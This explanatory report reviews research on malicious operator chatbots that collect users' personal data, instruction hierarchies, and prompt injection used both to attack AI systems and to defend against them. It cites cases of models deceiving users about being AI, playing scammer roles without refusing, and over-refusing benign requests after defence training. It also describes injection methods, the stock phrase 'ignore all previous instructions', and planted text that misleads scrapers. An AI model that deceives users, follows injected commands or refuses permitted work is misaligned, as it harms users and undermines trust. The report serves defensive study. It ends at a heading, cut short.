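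If the operator had said nothing about withholding answers, the same message should have produced the full solution. Users' instructions still matter where the operator's instructions allow them. Arguing is not supposed to help, because OpenAI wants its models to ignore commands, moral appeals and clever reasoning in lower-ranking messages about how to interpret higher-ranking rules.

Most people would probably want the tutor to behave like this, but the ranking depends on who gave an instruction, not on whether it serves the user. An operator's instruction to find out where the student lives would still outrank the student's objection, and only a rule from the provider could override it.

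### What providers forbid operators to do

Providers do sometimes overrule operators. In another of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a library's chatbot that it can reproduce any book in full. When a user asks for the complete text of a children's story, the model should refuse and offer a summary, because respect for copyright is a root-level rule.

OpenAI protects users less directly against the collection of their personal information. The 2025 Spec has a root-level privacy rule, but its wording and examples concern requests for information about other people, such as a mayor's personal phone number or the home addresses of a company's staff. A chatbot that asks its own user for their age and employer is not answering such a request. OpenAI's broader commitments are more relevant. It promises not to let its models be used for targeted manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and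 to safeguard people's privacy when they interact with AI. These promises cover every product built on its models, and Mowshowitz reports that they are unchanged in the 2026 version.

OpenAI also promises that people should be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only for its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other operators to be equally open but does not require it. Users of another operator's chatbot therefore have no general right under these rules to know what the operator told it to do.

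OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the rules around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Secretly drawing out someone's personal details would seem to violate another of the values, human agency, which OpenAI explains as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. However, OpenAI's additions on this subject are defaults, which operators can generally change. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing breaches of the law and the exposure of private information when it explains what root-level rules are for.

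Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains the clearest published rules against the kind of chatbot that Zhan and colleagues tested. Askell and Carlsmith write that operators may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should refuse to manipulate users against their own interests or to help with illegal acts against them, including unauthorised data collection. It should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

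Such rules are hard to apply because the model can read the operator's instructions but can't see what the operator does with users' answers. A request for personal data may be legitimate, since a shop needs a customer's name and address and a clinic's chatbot has to ask about symptoms. OpenAI forbids its models to help with illegal behaviour whoever asks, so they should refuse an operator who openly describes a fraud. If an instruction is ambiguous, though, they should assume good intentions and not judge the user or the developer. Models sometimes refuse to collect personal data, but the trial by Zhan and colleagues shows that operators can overcome such refusals.

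OpenAI accepts that a model's behaviour can't prevent every misuse. It cites spam and scams, where the harm depends on how people use the text, and says it deals with these mainly through usage policies and other measures outside the model. It also doesn't want models to inform on people. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that models should pursue by themselves, and the 2025 Spec forbids them to enforce law or morality. A model that recognises a malicious operator should therefore refuse to help but leave enforcement to the company, which monitors use automatically and has people review suspicious cases. The company can't provide this second safeguard when the operator runs a downloaded model.

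The rules also describe what providers want their models to do, and the models do not always comply. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own statement that the models now in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the 2026 test by Gressel and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 admitted to being an AI only when the questioner objected to the deception on ethical grounds, despite the rule in Anthropic's constitution. Perhaps the model treated a simple question as part of a role-play rather than as sincere. The result suggests that the provider's rule could still override the operator's, but only after something in the conversation made the ethical issue plain, and a trusting user has no reason to raise that issue.

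### When a model drifts from its instructions

A chatbot can also stop following its operator's instructions without anyone challenging them. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues gave pairs of chatbots separate system prompts, had them talk to each other, and regularly checked whether each was still following its prompt. GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 both drifted significantly from their prompts within eight rounds of conversation.

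The researchers traced this to attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so it receives a shrinking share of attention. Meanwhile, the newest messages shift the reply towards whatever the user is talking about.

This problem seems to affect weak models more than strong ones. In the King's College trial, the small Mistral model soon stopped asking for personal details, while the largest Llama model kept asking. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the models in both studies are now old. Developers have since worked hard on making models follow instructions over long conversations, because honest operators need this too.

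Drift gives users little protection, because the operator may already have some answers by the time the model stops following its instructions. On services that accept new system instructions during a chat, the operator can also repeat the original ones.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A long chat may therefore weaken both a malicious operator's instructions and the provider's rules that should restrain that operator, and nobody seems to have measured which weakens first. OpenAI also warns that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. ChatGPT then leaves out part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know what is missing.

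### When a web page gives the orders

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues hijacked a search assistant run by an honest operator, Microsoft. Text on a web page was enough to make the assistant try to get the user's name. That text should have had no authority in the instruction hierarchy, but it overrode Microsoft's instructions and the user's wishes. OpenAI had not yet published its method for teaching models to rank instructions.

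OpenAI's current approach is to treat web pages, attached files and quoted text as information, even when they contain orders. In one example from its 2025 Spec, a web page contains an instruction for any visiting language model to put a particular link in its reply. The model should leave the link out. OpenAI explains that the link might lead to a malicious site, and that a more complex instruction could get the model to leak the user's information, as Greshake and colleagues had shown.

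In another example, which involves no obvious attack, a user asks about a tax credit and gives the assistant their income and social security number. The assistant finds a page that recommends checking eligibility at a web address with both figures added to it. Opening that address would send the figures to whoever runs the site, even though the user gave them only to the chatbot and the operator did nothing wrong. The assistant should look for official guidance instead.

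A model can't ignore every instruction it finds in outside material, because users often want it to follow some of them. People who use a coding assistant, for instance, expect it to obey the notes that a project's programmers have left for it. OpenAI wants its models to ignore instructions that have nothing to do with the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask first if the consequences could be serious. In another example, a shop's operator tells the model to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences but not to let them affect anything else. The preferences ask for a particular closing phrase and for free shipping. The model should use the phrase and refuse the free shipping, which is harder than ignoring the preferences altogether because it has to separate two orders in the same text.

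Attackers have also had more opportunities since 2023, because many assistants can now read a user's e-mail and documents. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations on products in everyday use where a crafted e-mail, invitation or shared document made the assistant give away information. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the attacks got past filters designed to catch them. In other work it cites, the model could read instructions that the user could not see, so even a careful user who inspected the page or message would find nothing wrong.

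Spotlighting, one of the better-known defences, marks all outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. According to Breitinger and colleagues, it reduced successful attacks from over 50% to below 2%. Its inventors warned that an attacker who learns how a fixed marking works can imitate it. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's 2026 Spec lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, alongside harmful instructions from users or developers and the model's own failures.

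### How well current models resist

Researchers usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction. The rate depends as much on the attacks as on the model. For example, nearly all the models that Ye and colleagues tested could ignore a plain command in a web page, but a plain command is the easiest kind to resist.

Chen and colleagues tested both weak and strong attacks on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their defence places five artificial tokens before the model's input. These tokens are not words in any language, but strings of numbers that the researchers adjusted until the model tended to ignore injected instructions. The model itself stays the same, so an operator can leave the tokens out when security doesn't matter. Half of the training examples contained an injection, and the researchers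 adjusted the tokens to minimise

L(t) = −log p(y | t, x)

Here t stands for the five tokens and x for the input, including any injection. y is the undefended model's reply to the same input without an injection, and p is the probability that the model gives y. The loss L is small when p is close to 1, so reducing L makes the model more likely to reply as though the injection were not there. Wallace and colleagues pursued the same aim by training the whole model.

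With the tokens in place, attacks written by people succeeded in only 0.24% of cases on the largest set of tests, which had more than 31,000 examples. The researchers then used a computer to search for the most effective wording, based on details of the model and the defence. These attacks succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2% without the defence. The 0.24% and 48.8% come from different sets of tests, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much adapting an attack to the defence helps, but it is so large that the 0.24% can't be taken as evidence that the models were secure.

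The computer search also needs access to the model's internal numbers. An attacker has this access only if the model is one that anyone can download and the attacker has found out which one it is. In these tests, the attack only had to make the model begin its reply with a certain word.

Other defences have done worse against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time by tailoring their attacks to each one. Some of the doubts about these methods therefore come from people who design them, since Carlini also worked on the five-token defence.

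Persistence helps an attacker as well. In November 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of strong attacks compiled by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 4.7% of the time, but at least one of ten succeeded in about 34% of cases, and at least one of a hundred in 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts would succeed is

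1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured success rate after a hundred attempts is much lower, so some of the test situations must have been far harder to attack than others. Opus 4.5 was one of the most resistant models at the time, but it is now a year old and newer models may do better. Even so, a low success rate for single attempts doesn't show that they would withstand a hundred.

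Training a model to resist injection can also make it refuse harmless requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two unrelated exam questions in one message. An ordinary version of Llama 3 refused to answer the second question 4% of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused 90% of the time, and its accuracy on the second questions fell from 62% to 5%. It still answered most of the first questions. Training examples for such defences often put the attack at the end of the text, and the model had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as an attack. Adding a single word common in attacks also made refusals of harmless requests much more frequent, while adding a comparable technical term did not.

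These were small models with published defences, and the largest providers may train theirs more carefully. But the results show that a model can score well against standard attacks by recognising what they look like, without learning whose instructions to follow. High scores on such tests may therefore be weak evidence that a model will resist unfamiliar attacks.

Nearly all of these measurements concern text from a third party. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator and the user are both honest and that only the outside material is hostile. But a person being questioned by a malicious chatbot is its user, and a user's messages carry more authority than a web page, though less than the operator's instructions. The low success rate of instructions planted in web pages is therefore not a reliable estimate of the user's chance of redirecting the chatbot.

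### The same training protects a dishonest operator

In another of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar, and the model refuses. The dealer needs this protection, but a model that has learned to refuse such orders has also learned to disregard a user who tells it to stop asking personal questions, if the operator wants it to ask them. The instruction hierarchy ranks people by their role in the conversation, and a fraudster who writes the system prompt has the same role as the dealer. Users therefore find it harder to override the instructions of either one when a model follows the hierarchy more reliably.

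OpenAI says it allows operators so much control because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be less competitive in an open market. This is a reasonable argument about a shop whose chatbot is annoyingly limited, since customers notice and can go elsewhere. It doesn't work for a malicious chatbot, because users can't avoid an operator for instructions they don't know about. In the King's College trial, people trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the benign ones, so competition would put little pressure on the operators of such chatbots.

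Letting users overrule operators would not be a good solution either, because the maths tutor would give away its answers and the dealer's chatbot would be useless. Provider rules that no operator can change, like Anthropic's, are a better way to protect users because they leave the rest of the operator's authority intact. But they depend on the model recognising that an operator is acting against the user, and polite questions about someone's life are little evidence of that.

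How much all this protects a malicious operator depends on the model. In Ye and colleagues' test, the only model that often followed a plain injected command was a small open one, the kind an operator can run cheaply and without a provider seeing what it does. The leading commercial models are harder to redirect, but their providers set stricter rules and can close the operator's account. An operator who wants to avoid the provider may therefore end up with a model that is easier for others to manipulate, although open models are also improving. Users normally can't tell which kind of model they are talking to.

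## Prompt injection by the person being questioned

The best-known form of defensive prompt injection began as a joke on social media. Someone who suspects that an account is a bot replies "ignore all previous instructions" and adds a silly request. If the account carries out the request, onlookers conclude that a language model is running it. Researchers have since tested many such messages and found them much less effective than the jokes suggest.

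### "Ignore all previous instructions"

The trick is slightly older than the term "prompt injection". Jon Cefalu of the start-up Preamble wrote in a comment on a blog post by the security specialist Schneier (2022) that he had discovered the weakness on 3 May 2022 and reported it the same day. The weakness became widely known in September, when Twitter users hijacked the bot that promoted remote work. Know Your Meme's *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, traces the habit to a user who got that bot to accept responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

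The phrase "ignore all previous instructions" became famous in 2024. That July, Toby Muresianu posted a joke about President Biden, and an account that claimed to belong to a long-time Democrat replied that it was not going to vote. Muresianu found the reply artificial, asked for a poem about tangerines and got one, as Johnson, Russell and Vaitkus (2024) recount in the radio programme *Ignore all previous instructions, continue messing with the bots*. His video about the trick drew more than 1.5 million views in two days.

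A month later the security company CyberCX described Green Cicada, a network of at least 5,000 accounts on X that it traced to a language model based in China. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), prompt injection had exposed some of the suspected accounts. These accounts spread political opinions and did not question people about their lives. But they ran on language models, as malicious chatbots do, so prompt injection might work on those chatbots too.

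### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

People post screenshots when the trick works but have little reason to post an angry reply or the lack of one, so nobody knows how often it fails. In one case from May 2024, an account answered the phrase with a picture of a horse made of typed characters. According to Know Your Meme, others tried to repeat this and could not.

A successful injection doesn't prove much about whether an account is a bot, either. IFLScience points out that some people like writing poems, following instructions or playing along to annoy others. In the tangerine case, the account's replies have since disappeared, and Know Your Meme still calls it an alleged bot.

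The phrase cannot expose a bot that never answers replies. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) examined at least 686 accounts that used language models to comment on American elections. The accounts posted more than 130,000 replies to other people but never responded when somebody answered them. They were identifiable by their mistakes instead. One post introduced its author as a language model trained by OpenAI, and others ended with a note that the text complied with its instructions.

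Experiments are more informative because the researchers know which party is the machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. In five-minute games, participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a shy young person who used slang. In a later 15-minute version, participants chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time. People who knew a lot about language models did no better than anyone else.

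Participants in the five-minute games rarely used the famous phrase or similar stock commands, but those who did were among the most accurate. Those who typed nonsense or said something bizarre were also among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these messages improved accuracy or whether skilled players happened to use them. The players had an advantage over most people online because they could compare the machine's reply with a real person's.

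*IMPersona* (2025), a study of models that impersonate particular individuals, reports less success. Jailbreaking messages and general tests for AI worked less well than questions about where the other party was or what was happening there. Many users relied on well-known tricks that no longer worked on newer models. In the Turing test, by contrast, asking about the weather was one of the least effective strategies. This may be because someone who knows the person being impersonated can check an answer about that person's surroundings, while a stranger usually can't.

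Arntz (2026), in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human*, reports that the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado chatted with several accounts that promoted adult content. The accounts asked where he lived, what he liked and what he did for work, much as romance scammers do when they choose targets. They stayed in character when he obviously tried to expose them, but one followed an instruction he had disguised. Arntz does not consider this conclusive, and the result doesn't identify the model or show how much of the conversation a machine wrote.

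### A systematic test in 2024

The most thorough test of such messages comes from three researchers who later worked on the romance-baiting study. Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024), in *Are You Human?*, collected 210 messages and tried them on nine leading models of August 2024. The messages were of two kinds:

- An implicit challenge is meant to make a hidden model drop its assigned role, as the famous phrase does. The collection had 165 of these, many of them taken from earlier research on jailbreaking.
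- An explicit challenge is a small task that people find easy and models then found hard, such as counting letters or comparing decimals. There were 45 of these.

The explicit tasks were hard because models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. The researchers also required a very short answer, which made the tasks harder because models of that time usually did better when they could write out their reasoning first.

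Each model played two separate roles, a car salesman and a scammer who claimed to work for the US tax authority. The scammer's system prompt told the model to get the target's address, date of birth and social security number, so this character was both an impostor and a malicious chatbot. None of the models refused either role.

The researchers also tested two levels of preparation. An unprepared model had only its role, while a prepared one also had examples of explicit challenges and advice on handling implicit ones. Even the unprepared models had some protection, since both roles included an order to pass as human. The scammer also had an order to end the conversation if anyone accused it of being an AI.

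Every test consisted of a scripted opening message from the model's character, one challenge and one reply. A program checked the answers to the explicit tasks. GPT-4o judged whether replies to the implicit challenges had broken character, and its judgments matched the researchers' own about 93% of the time on average.

Implicit challenges exposed the model in 22.9% of cases and explicit ones in 78.4%. The next table combines both kinds and shows how often a challenge exposed each model.

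| Model | Salesman, unprepared | Salesman, prepared | Scammer, unprepared | Scammer, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86% | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 26% | 61% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 20% | 36% | 25% |
| Mistral Large | 46% | 35% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 32% | 11% | 36% | 21% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 31% | 15% | 32% | 15% |
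| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 13% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 9% | 34% | 19% |
| Average | 43% | 21% | 43% | 29% |

Preparation halved the average for the salesman and cut it by about a third for the scammer. This is bad for users, because an operator can prepare a model just by adding text to the system prompt. The choice of model made an even bigger difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro was several times easier to expose than GPT-4o.

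The type of challenge that worked best also varied by model. Explicit challenges exposed Mistral's model 69% of the time, less than the average for all models, while one group of implicit challenges exposed it 93% of the time.

The table mostly reflects implicit challenges, which made up nearly four-fifths of the total. It also contains an early sign that explicit challenges would not work for long. Challenges exposed GPT-4o as a prepared salesman in only 9% of tests. Even if all the successful challenges had been explicit, explicit challenges would have exposed it less than half the time.

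The 78.4% may also overstate how well explicit challenges work in a real conversation. The models often ignored the task and stayed in their role, which the program counted as a failure. The salesman had instructions to act confused by questions unrelated to cars. A human salesman might react the same way if a customer suddenly set an arithmetic problem.

### Participants who used models themselves

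Gressel and colleagues also gave the challenges to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. In the first study, 41 people played the salesman or the scammer and responded to implicit challenges. The judging system classified 52% of them as AI. The researchers read the replies and found that 20 of the 41 had used language models. Some had written fluently in languages that few of the workers were likely to know.

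After the researchers removed these 20, the system recognised 89% of the remaining replies as human. It misclassified the other 11%, which were mostly lazy replies such as "good" or "sure". Many participants were confused or annoyed at being treated like a bot, which is a drawback of trying this on a real person.

In the second study, 93 people each attempted 40 explicit challenges. The researchers excluded 37 participants for problems such as apparent use of AI or finishing implausibly fast. The other 56 people passed 78% of the challenges, while the best model passed 56%. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers had removed the most careless participants and did not ask the rest to play a role.

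The researchers present detecting AI use as a second purpose for their method, but it also reveals a problem with the first. A worker who pastes every message into a language model and copies back the answer will sometimes fail an implicit challenge, so a failure doesn't show whether the account is fully automated or run by a person using a model. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the other party wrote the words themselves, but it does matter to someone who assumes that an exposed bot has no human operator watching.

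### What a single reply can tell the user

Suppose that a user thinks it equally likely that the other party is a bot or a person, and sends one challenge. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a bot after the reply:

P(bot | reply) = P(reply | bot) × P(bot) / [P(reply | bot) × P(bot) + P(reply | person) × P(person)]

For an implicit challenge, assume first that no person ever follows one. A reply that follows it then proves that the other party is a bot. But models resisted 77.1% of these challenges, so the usual result is an ordinary reply, and the probability of a bot becomes

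0.771 × 0.5 / (0.771 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

Someone who sends the famous phrase and gets a puzzled answer has learned very little, because the chance that the other party is a bot has fallen only from 50% to about 44%.

People do sometimes follow such challenges, so assuming that they never do also makes the defence look more reliable than it is. The judging system thought 11% of human replies looked like those of a bot. At that rate, an apparent success raises the chance of a bot to about 68% instead of 100%. A careful reader would probably do better than the system, since a person who just types "sure" has not really followed the instruction, but even a careful reader could not tell a person who writes the poem for fun from a bot.

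Explicit challenges give the user better evidence. The models in the benchmark failed 78.4% of them and people failed 22%, so a failure raises the chance that the other party is a bot from 50% to about 78%, and a correct answer lowers it to about 22%. These figures hold only if people attempt the task. If half of all real people ignored it or got it wrong, a failure would raise the chance only to about 61%.

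The probability that an account is a bot also depends on how common bots are among the accounts that contact someone. If one in twenty is a bot, a failed explicit task raises the probability from 5% to about 16%, so the other party is still probably a person.

A model that resists one challenge is likely to resist others too, so sending more challenges helps less than it would if the results were independent. With independent results, five ordinary replies to five implicit challenges would lower the chance that the user is talking to a bot from 50% to about 21%. A user could have sent many challenges to a well-prepared GPT-4o and become wrongly convinced that a person was answering.

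### How newer models change the result

The leading models can now do these small counting and arithmetic tasks easily. Many reason through a problem before they reply, in text that the user may not see, so demanding a short answer no longer stops them from reasoning. Gressel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their challenges might soon become obsolete, especially once models could use outside tools. A small model running on a dishonest operator's computer may still fail some of the challenges, and any model may ignore a task that doesn't suit its role.

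The next table shows what happens as models improve. It again starts from even odds and assumes that people pass 78% of explicit challenges.

| Reply to an explicit challenge | Average model in the 2024 tests | Best model in the 2024 tests | A model that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 78% chance of a bot | 67% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 22% chance of a bot | 42% | 56% |

If a model never fails the test, a correct answer makes it slightly more likely that the other party is a bot, and a wrong answer shows that it is a person. A user who still took wrong answers as the sign of a bot would accept every bot and reject only real people.

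In *Bot or Human?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) had already proposed asking some questions that are easy for people but hard for models, and others that are hard for people but easy for models, such as recalling a long list of facts. The second kind should stay useful for longer, though an operator can tell the model to pretend not to know. In Jones and Bergen's games, people who judged a partner to be human because the partner didn't know something were right unusually often.

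The best recent evidence on current systems comes from research on online surveys, where the problem is AI agents (models that can operate a web browser) posing as paid participants. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people they had met in person. Some tests caught fewer than 5% of the agents. Five were effective, meaning each caught more than 40% of commercial agents given simple instructions and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of people. None of the five relied on AI being less capable than people. Two used prompt injection, and another asked for something a model can do and a person normally can't.

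Together, the five tests caught every commercial agent that worked without human help. They also caught six agents that experts had built to avoid detection without knowing what the tests were. The most effective test analysed how the participant typed, and it caught all these agents on its own, so the combined result doesn't show that prompt injection still works well. Someone in a chat can't use that test because they can't see how the other party types. The injections were also in text that only an agent could read, so a person couldn't play along.

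Failure rates differed greatly between platforms. On Prolific, 6% of participants failed at least one of the five tests, not much more than the 2.4% of people tested in person. On Mechanical Turk, where Gressel and colleagues had found many participants using models, 41% failed at least one.

In *Just Be Human*, Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) use a test that does not depend on ability. They gave 11 questions from research on biases in human judgement to 914 people and 12 language models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also included a system that another researcher had built to pass as human in surveys. A program then learned to tell people from models by the overall pattern of their answers, correct or not.

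The researchers always tested the program on a model it had not seen. They measured the probability that it would rate a random set of model answers as more machine-like than a random set of human answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.993, and the result for the system built to pass as human was 0.983. With only three questions, the average was almost the same.

The method looks promising, but it needs a trained program and a large collection of earlier answers, so it is a tool for websites rather than for a user alone in a chat. Dgani and colleagues have not shown that it would work against an operator who knew the questions and gave the model typical human answers to copy. The designer of the system they tested had prepared it for other tests, not this one.

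### What the user might want to achieve

The studies above mostly measured whether a message could unmask a bot. Unmasking could immediately end the deception of someone who believes that a new friend is a person. It does not help users of a malicious chatbot that is openly presented as a machine, since they already know what it is. They might instead want to stop the questions, learn the operator's instructions or get back what they have already disclosed.

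None of these studies measured whether an injection can stop a chatbot's questions. In the 2024 benchmark, each conversation ended after a single reply, so a model that broke character might have returned to its role in the next message. The system prompt and the injected message would both have stayed in the conversation, and which one the model follows may change from one reply to the next. A weak model can certainly stray from its task, as Mistral's did in the King's College trial when participants merely asked it questions. But better models are trained to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and a user can stop the chatbot's questions more reliably by leaving the chat.

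A user can in principle learn a chatbot's instructions, and The Decoder reported in 2022 that the remote-work bot had disclosed its own. If a malicious chatbot revealed an instruction to collect personal information, the user could stop answering and show the reply to the platform or the provider.

It is hard to know whether such a disclosure is accurate, however, because a model asked for its instructions may invent something plausible or give only a loose summary. Linvill and Warren could be more confident because they had many accidental leaks from the same network, and some strange remarks about kittens and cash tips matched a system prompt that the Dolphin model's creator had published on a blog. A single user has only one reply and nothing to compare it with. A harmless-looking answer is even weaker evidence, since an operator can tell the model to hide its instructions, and those instructions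 may not describe what the operator does with the stored conversations.

Prompt injection cannot recover data that a person has already given the chatbot. A command to ignore earlier instructions only adds a sentence to the conversation, and the earlier text stays where it was. A model that follows the command writes its next reply as though those instructions did not apply. Popular explanations can suggest that the data is recoverable. Learn Prompting's *The Viral Rise of Prompt Injection*, a guide for the general public, for example, wrongly states that the command erases the model's short-term memory.

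Even if the model could forget, the operator's software may already have saved the messages where the model can't change them. If the user asks the chatbot to delete everything and it replies that it has, the reply is not evidence that anything was deleted. It may reassure the user while the operator still has their address, salary and employer's name.

An injection can therefore help most before the user has disclosed anything important. But people usually try one when they are already suspicious, and anyone suspicious enough to test a chatbot has good reason to stop giving it personal information, whatever the test shows.

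### When a person takes over or the operator notices

A challenge also works only if a model answers it. In scams with human staff, a worker may answer instead, and their natural reply may wrongly reassure the user.

Partial human help can be enough to defeat a test. In the survey research by Zhang and colleagues, the five tests always caught ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, when it worked alone, but only two-thirds of the time when it had more detailed instructions and a person's help. A flaw in the survey's design may explain part of the drop. Human help made no difference with another agent, Comet.

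An attempt also reveals to the operator that the user is suspicious. This sometimes helps the user, because romance scammers tend to drop people who keep raising doubts. But the operator may change the approach, hand the conversation to a more skilled worker or add the message to the model's examples of what to ignore. The prepared models in the 2024 benchmark had such examples and were much harder to expose.

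The last agent that Zhang and colleagues tested shows how far an operator can take this. Its designer knew every test and could repeatedly try the agent on the survey while improving it. None of the tests it faced caught the final version, although the designer left out one of the five effective tests for legal reasons. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run in a survey that paid $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money from surveys. But a scammer who hopes to take thousands of dollars from one victim could easily afford it, and a slow reply in a text conversation would not look strange.

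## Defensive instructions planted in profiles, web pages and servers

Someone who types a challenge into a chat must already suspect the other party, but people can also plant instructions in advance where an automated collector will read them, such as on a personal web page or a company's server. This is indirect prompt injection, the method used to hijack Bing Chat in 2023, but here the hidden text is meant to protect personal information instead of stealing it. The collector can copy useful details from what people have already published without talking to anyone, and a fraudster can then use those details to write convincing messages to them.

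### Collecting details from profile pages

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures*, tested how well ten language models could extract personal information from profiles. They gave each model a profile and asked for one detail at a time, such as the person's e-mail address, phone number, employer or education. The profiles included 100 invented ones written by GPT-4 and 300 real ones, of celebrities, nineteenth-century physicians and American professors.

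GPT-4 found every e-mail address in the invented profiles and 98% of the phone numbers. Older tools that search for fixed patterns did just as well on e-mail addresses, which all follow a similar format, but the best of them found only 36% of the phone numbers. GPT-4 took about a second per detail and cost less than a cent, so a fraudster could afford to go through thousands of pages.

Many people already disguise their contact details. About a third of the professors had spelled out the symbols in their e-mail address, and another third had put the address behind a link. GPT-4 still extracted 97% of the spelled-out addresses and all of the linked ones.

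### How planted text misled the models

The researchers then added text to the invented profiles that was invisible to human visitors. It contained false details and instructions for any model to disregard the real ones. GPT-4 then found none of the real e-mail addresses, and eight of the other nine models found 5% or fewer. Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, still found 54%.

The table compares this with other ways of protecting an e-mail address. The last column shows the best result from any of five older tools.

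| Protection | Addresses found by GPT-4 | Addresses found by the best older tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Symbols spelled out | 98% | 77% |
| Address behind a link | 99% | 100% |
| Address shown as a picture | 96–100% | 0% |
| Owner's name replaced by a placeholder | 81% | 0% |
| Planted text | 0% | 99% |
| Planted text and placeholder | 0% | 0% |

Planted text had almost no effect on the older tools because they don't follow instructions. A simple pattern search would still find nearly every e-mail address, so planted text protects an address only when combined with another defence. It is more useful for facts with no fixed format, such as a person's occupation, which older tools rarely extract correctly.

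GPT-4 scored zero on all eight kinds of information when the text was present, but one of Google's models still found half the phone numbers, and GPT-3.5 scored 56% on education. That 56% may overstate what GPT-3.5 found, because the score counts words that the model's answer shares with the correct one, and a false answer can share words such as "school".

### When the collector tries to resist

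Collectors often strip the code from a web page before giving it to a model, since small models perform poorly on long pages. This can remove planted text hidden in the code, so Liu and colleagues put theirs in the main text of the page.

The researchers also gave the collector several known defences against prompt injection, one at a time, using one of Google's PaLM 2 models. Without a defence, the model found 93% of the addresses on ordinary profiles and none on protected ones. With a defence that split words into different tokens, it found 48% on ordinary profiles and 22% on protected ones. The researchers give this example when they conclude that such defences have limited success. However, the model did better with another defence they tested, which separated the page from the collector's instructions with a random sequence of characters. It then found 99% of the addresses on ordinary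 profiles and 48% on protected ones. Someone who used this defence to collect addresses from 10,000 protected pages might get almost 5,000 real ones, but might not know which results were real.

The researchers did not test filters that detect prompt injection. They reasoned that a collector who knew a page contained planted text still couldn't tell the real details from the false ones. That reasoning now looks weak, because *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a filter that finds the injected text, removes it and passes on the rest of the page. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several other filters that work on a model's input. A filter might only need to remove the order to disregard the real details, since the model still extracted those details well when Liu and colleagues planted the false ones without that order.

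A collector could also give a screenshot of the page to a model that can read images. The planted text would not appear in the screenshot. Liu and colleagues suggest that website developers might mislead a model by altering images in ways people can't see, but did not test this.

### Why an unattended collector may be easier to mislead

Planted text has some advantages over a message typed in a chat. The operator of a malicious chatbot can expect users to challenge it and can prepare the model with examples, but a collector reads thousands of pages by strangers, and its operator can't prepare it for each one. Nor is a worker following along who could notice something odd and take over.

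The collector's mistakes are also harder to notice. A chatbot that suddenly writes a poem has obviously gone wrong, but a false phone number in the right format looks like any other database entry until somebody calls it. The collector may also ask for each detail only once, so a single wrong answer is enough to leave a false entry, whereas a chatbot that drops its role for one reply can return to it in the next.

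Planted text is less likely to work on models that follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives a web page less authority than a user's message. The page's owner also gets no reply, so they can't tell whether a collector ever visited or was misled by the text.

### Traps for automated intruders

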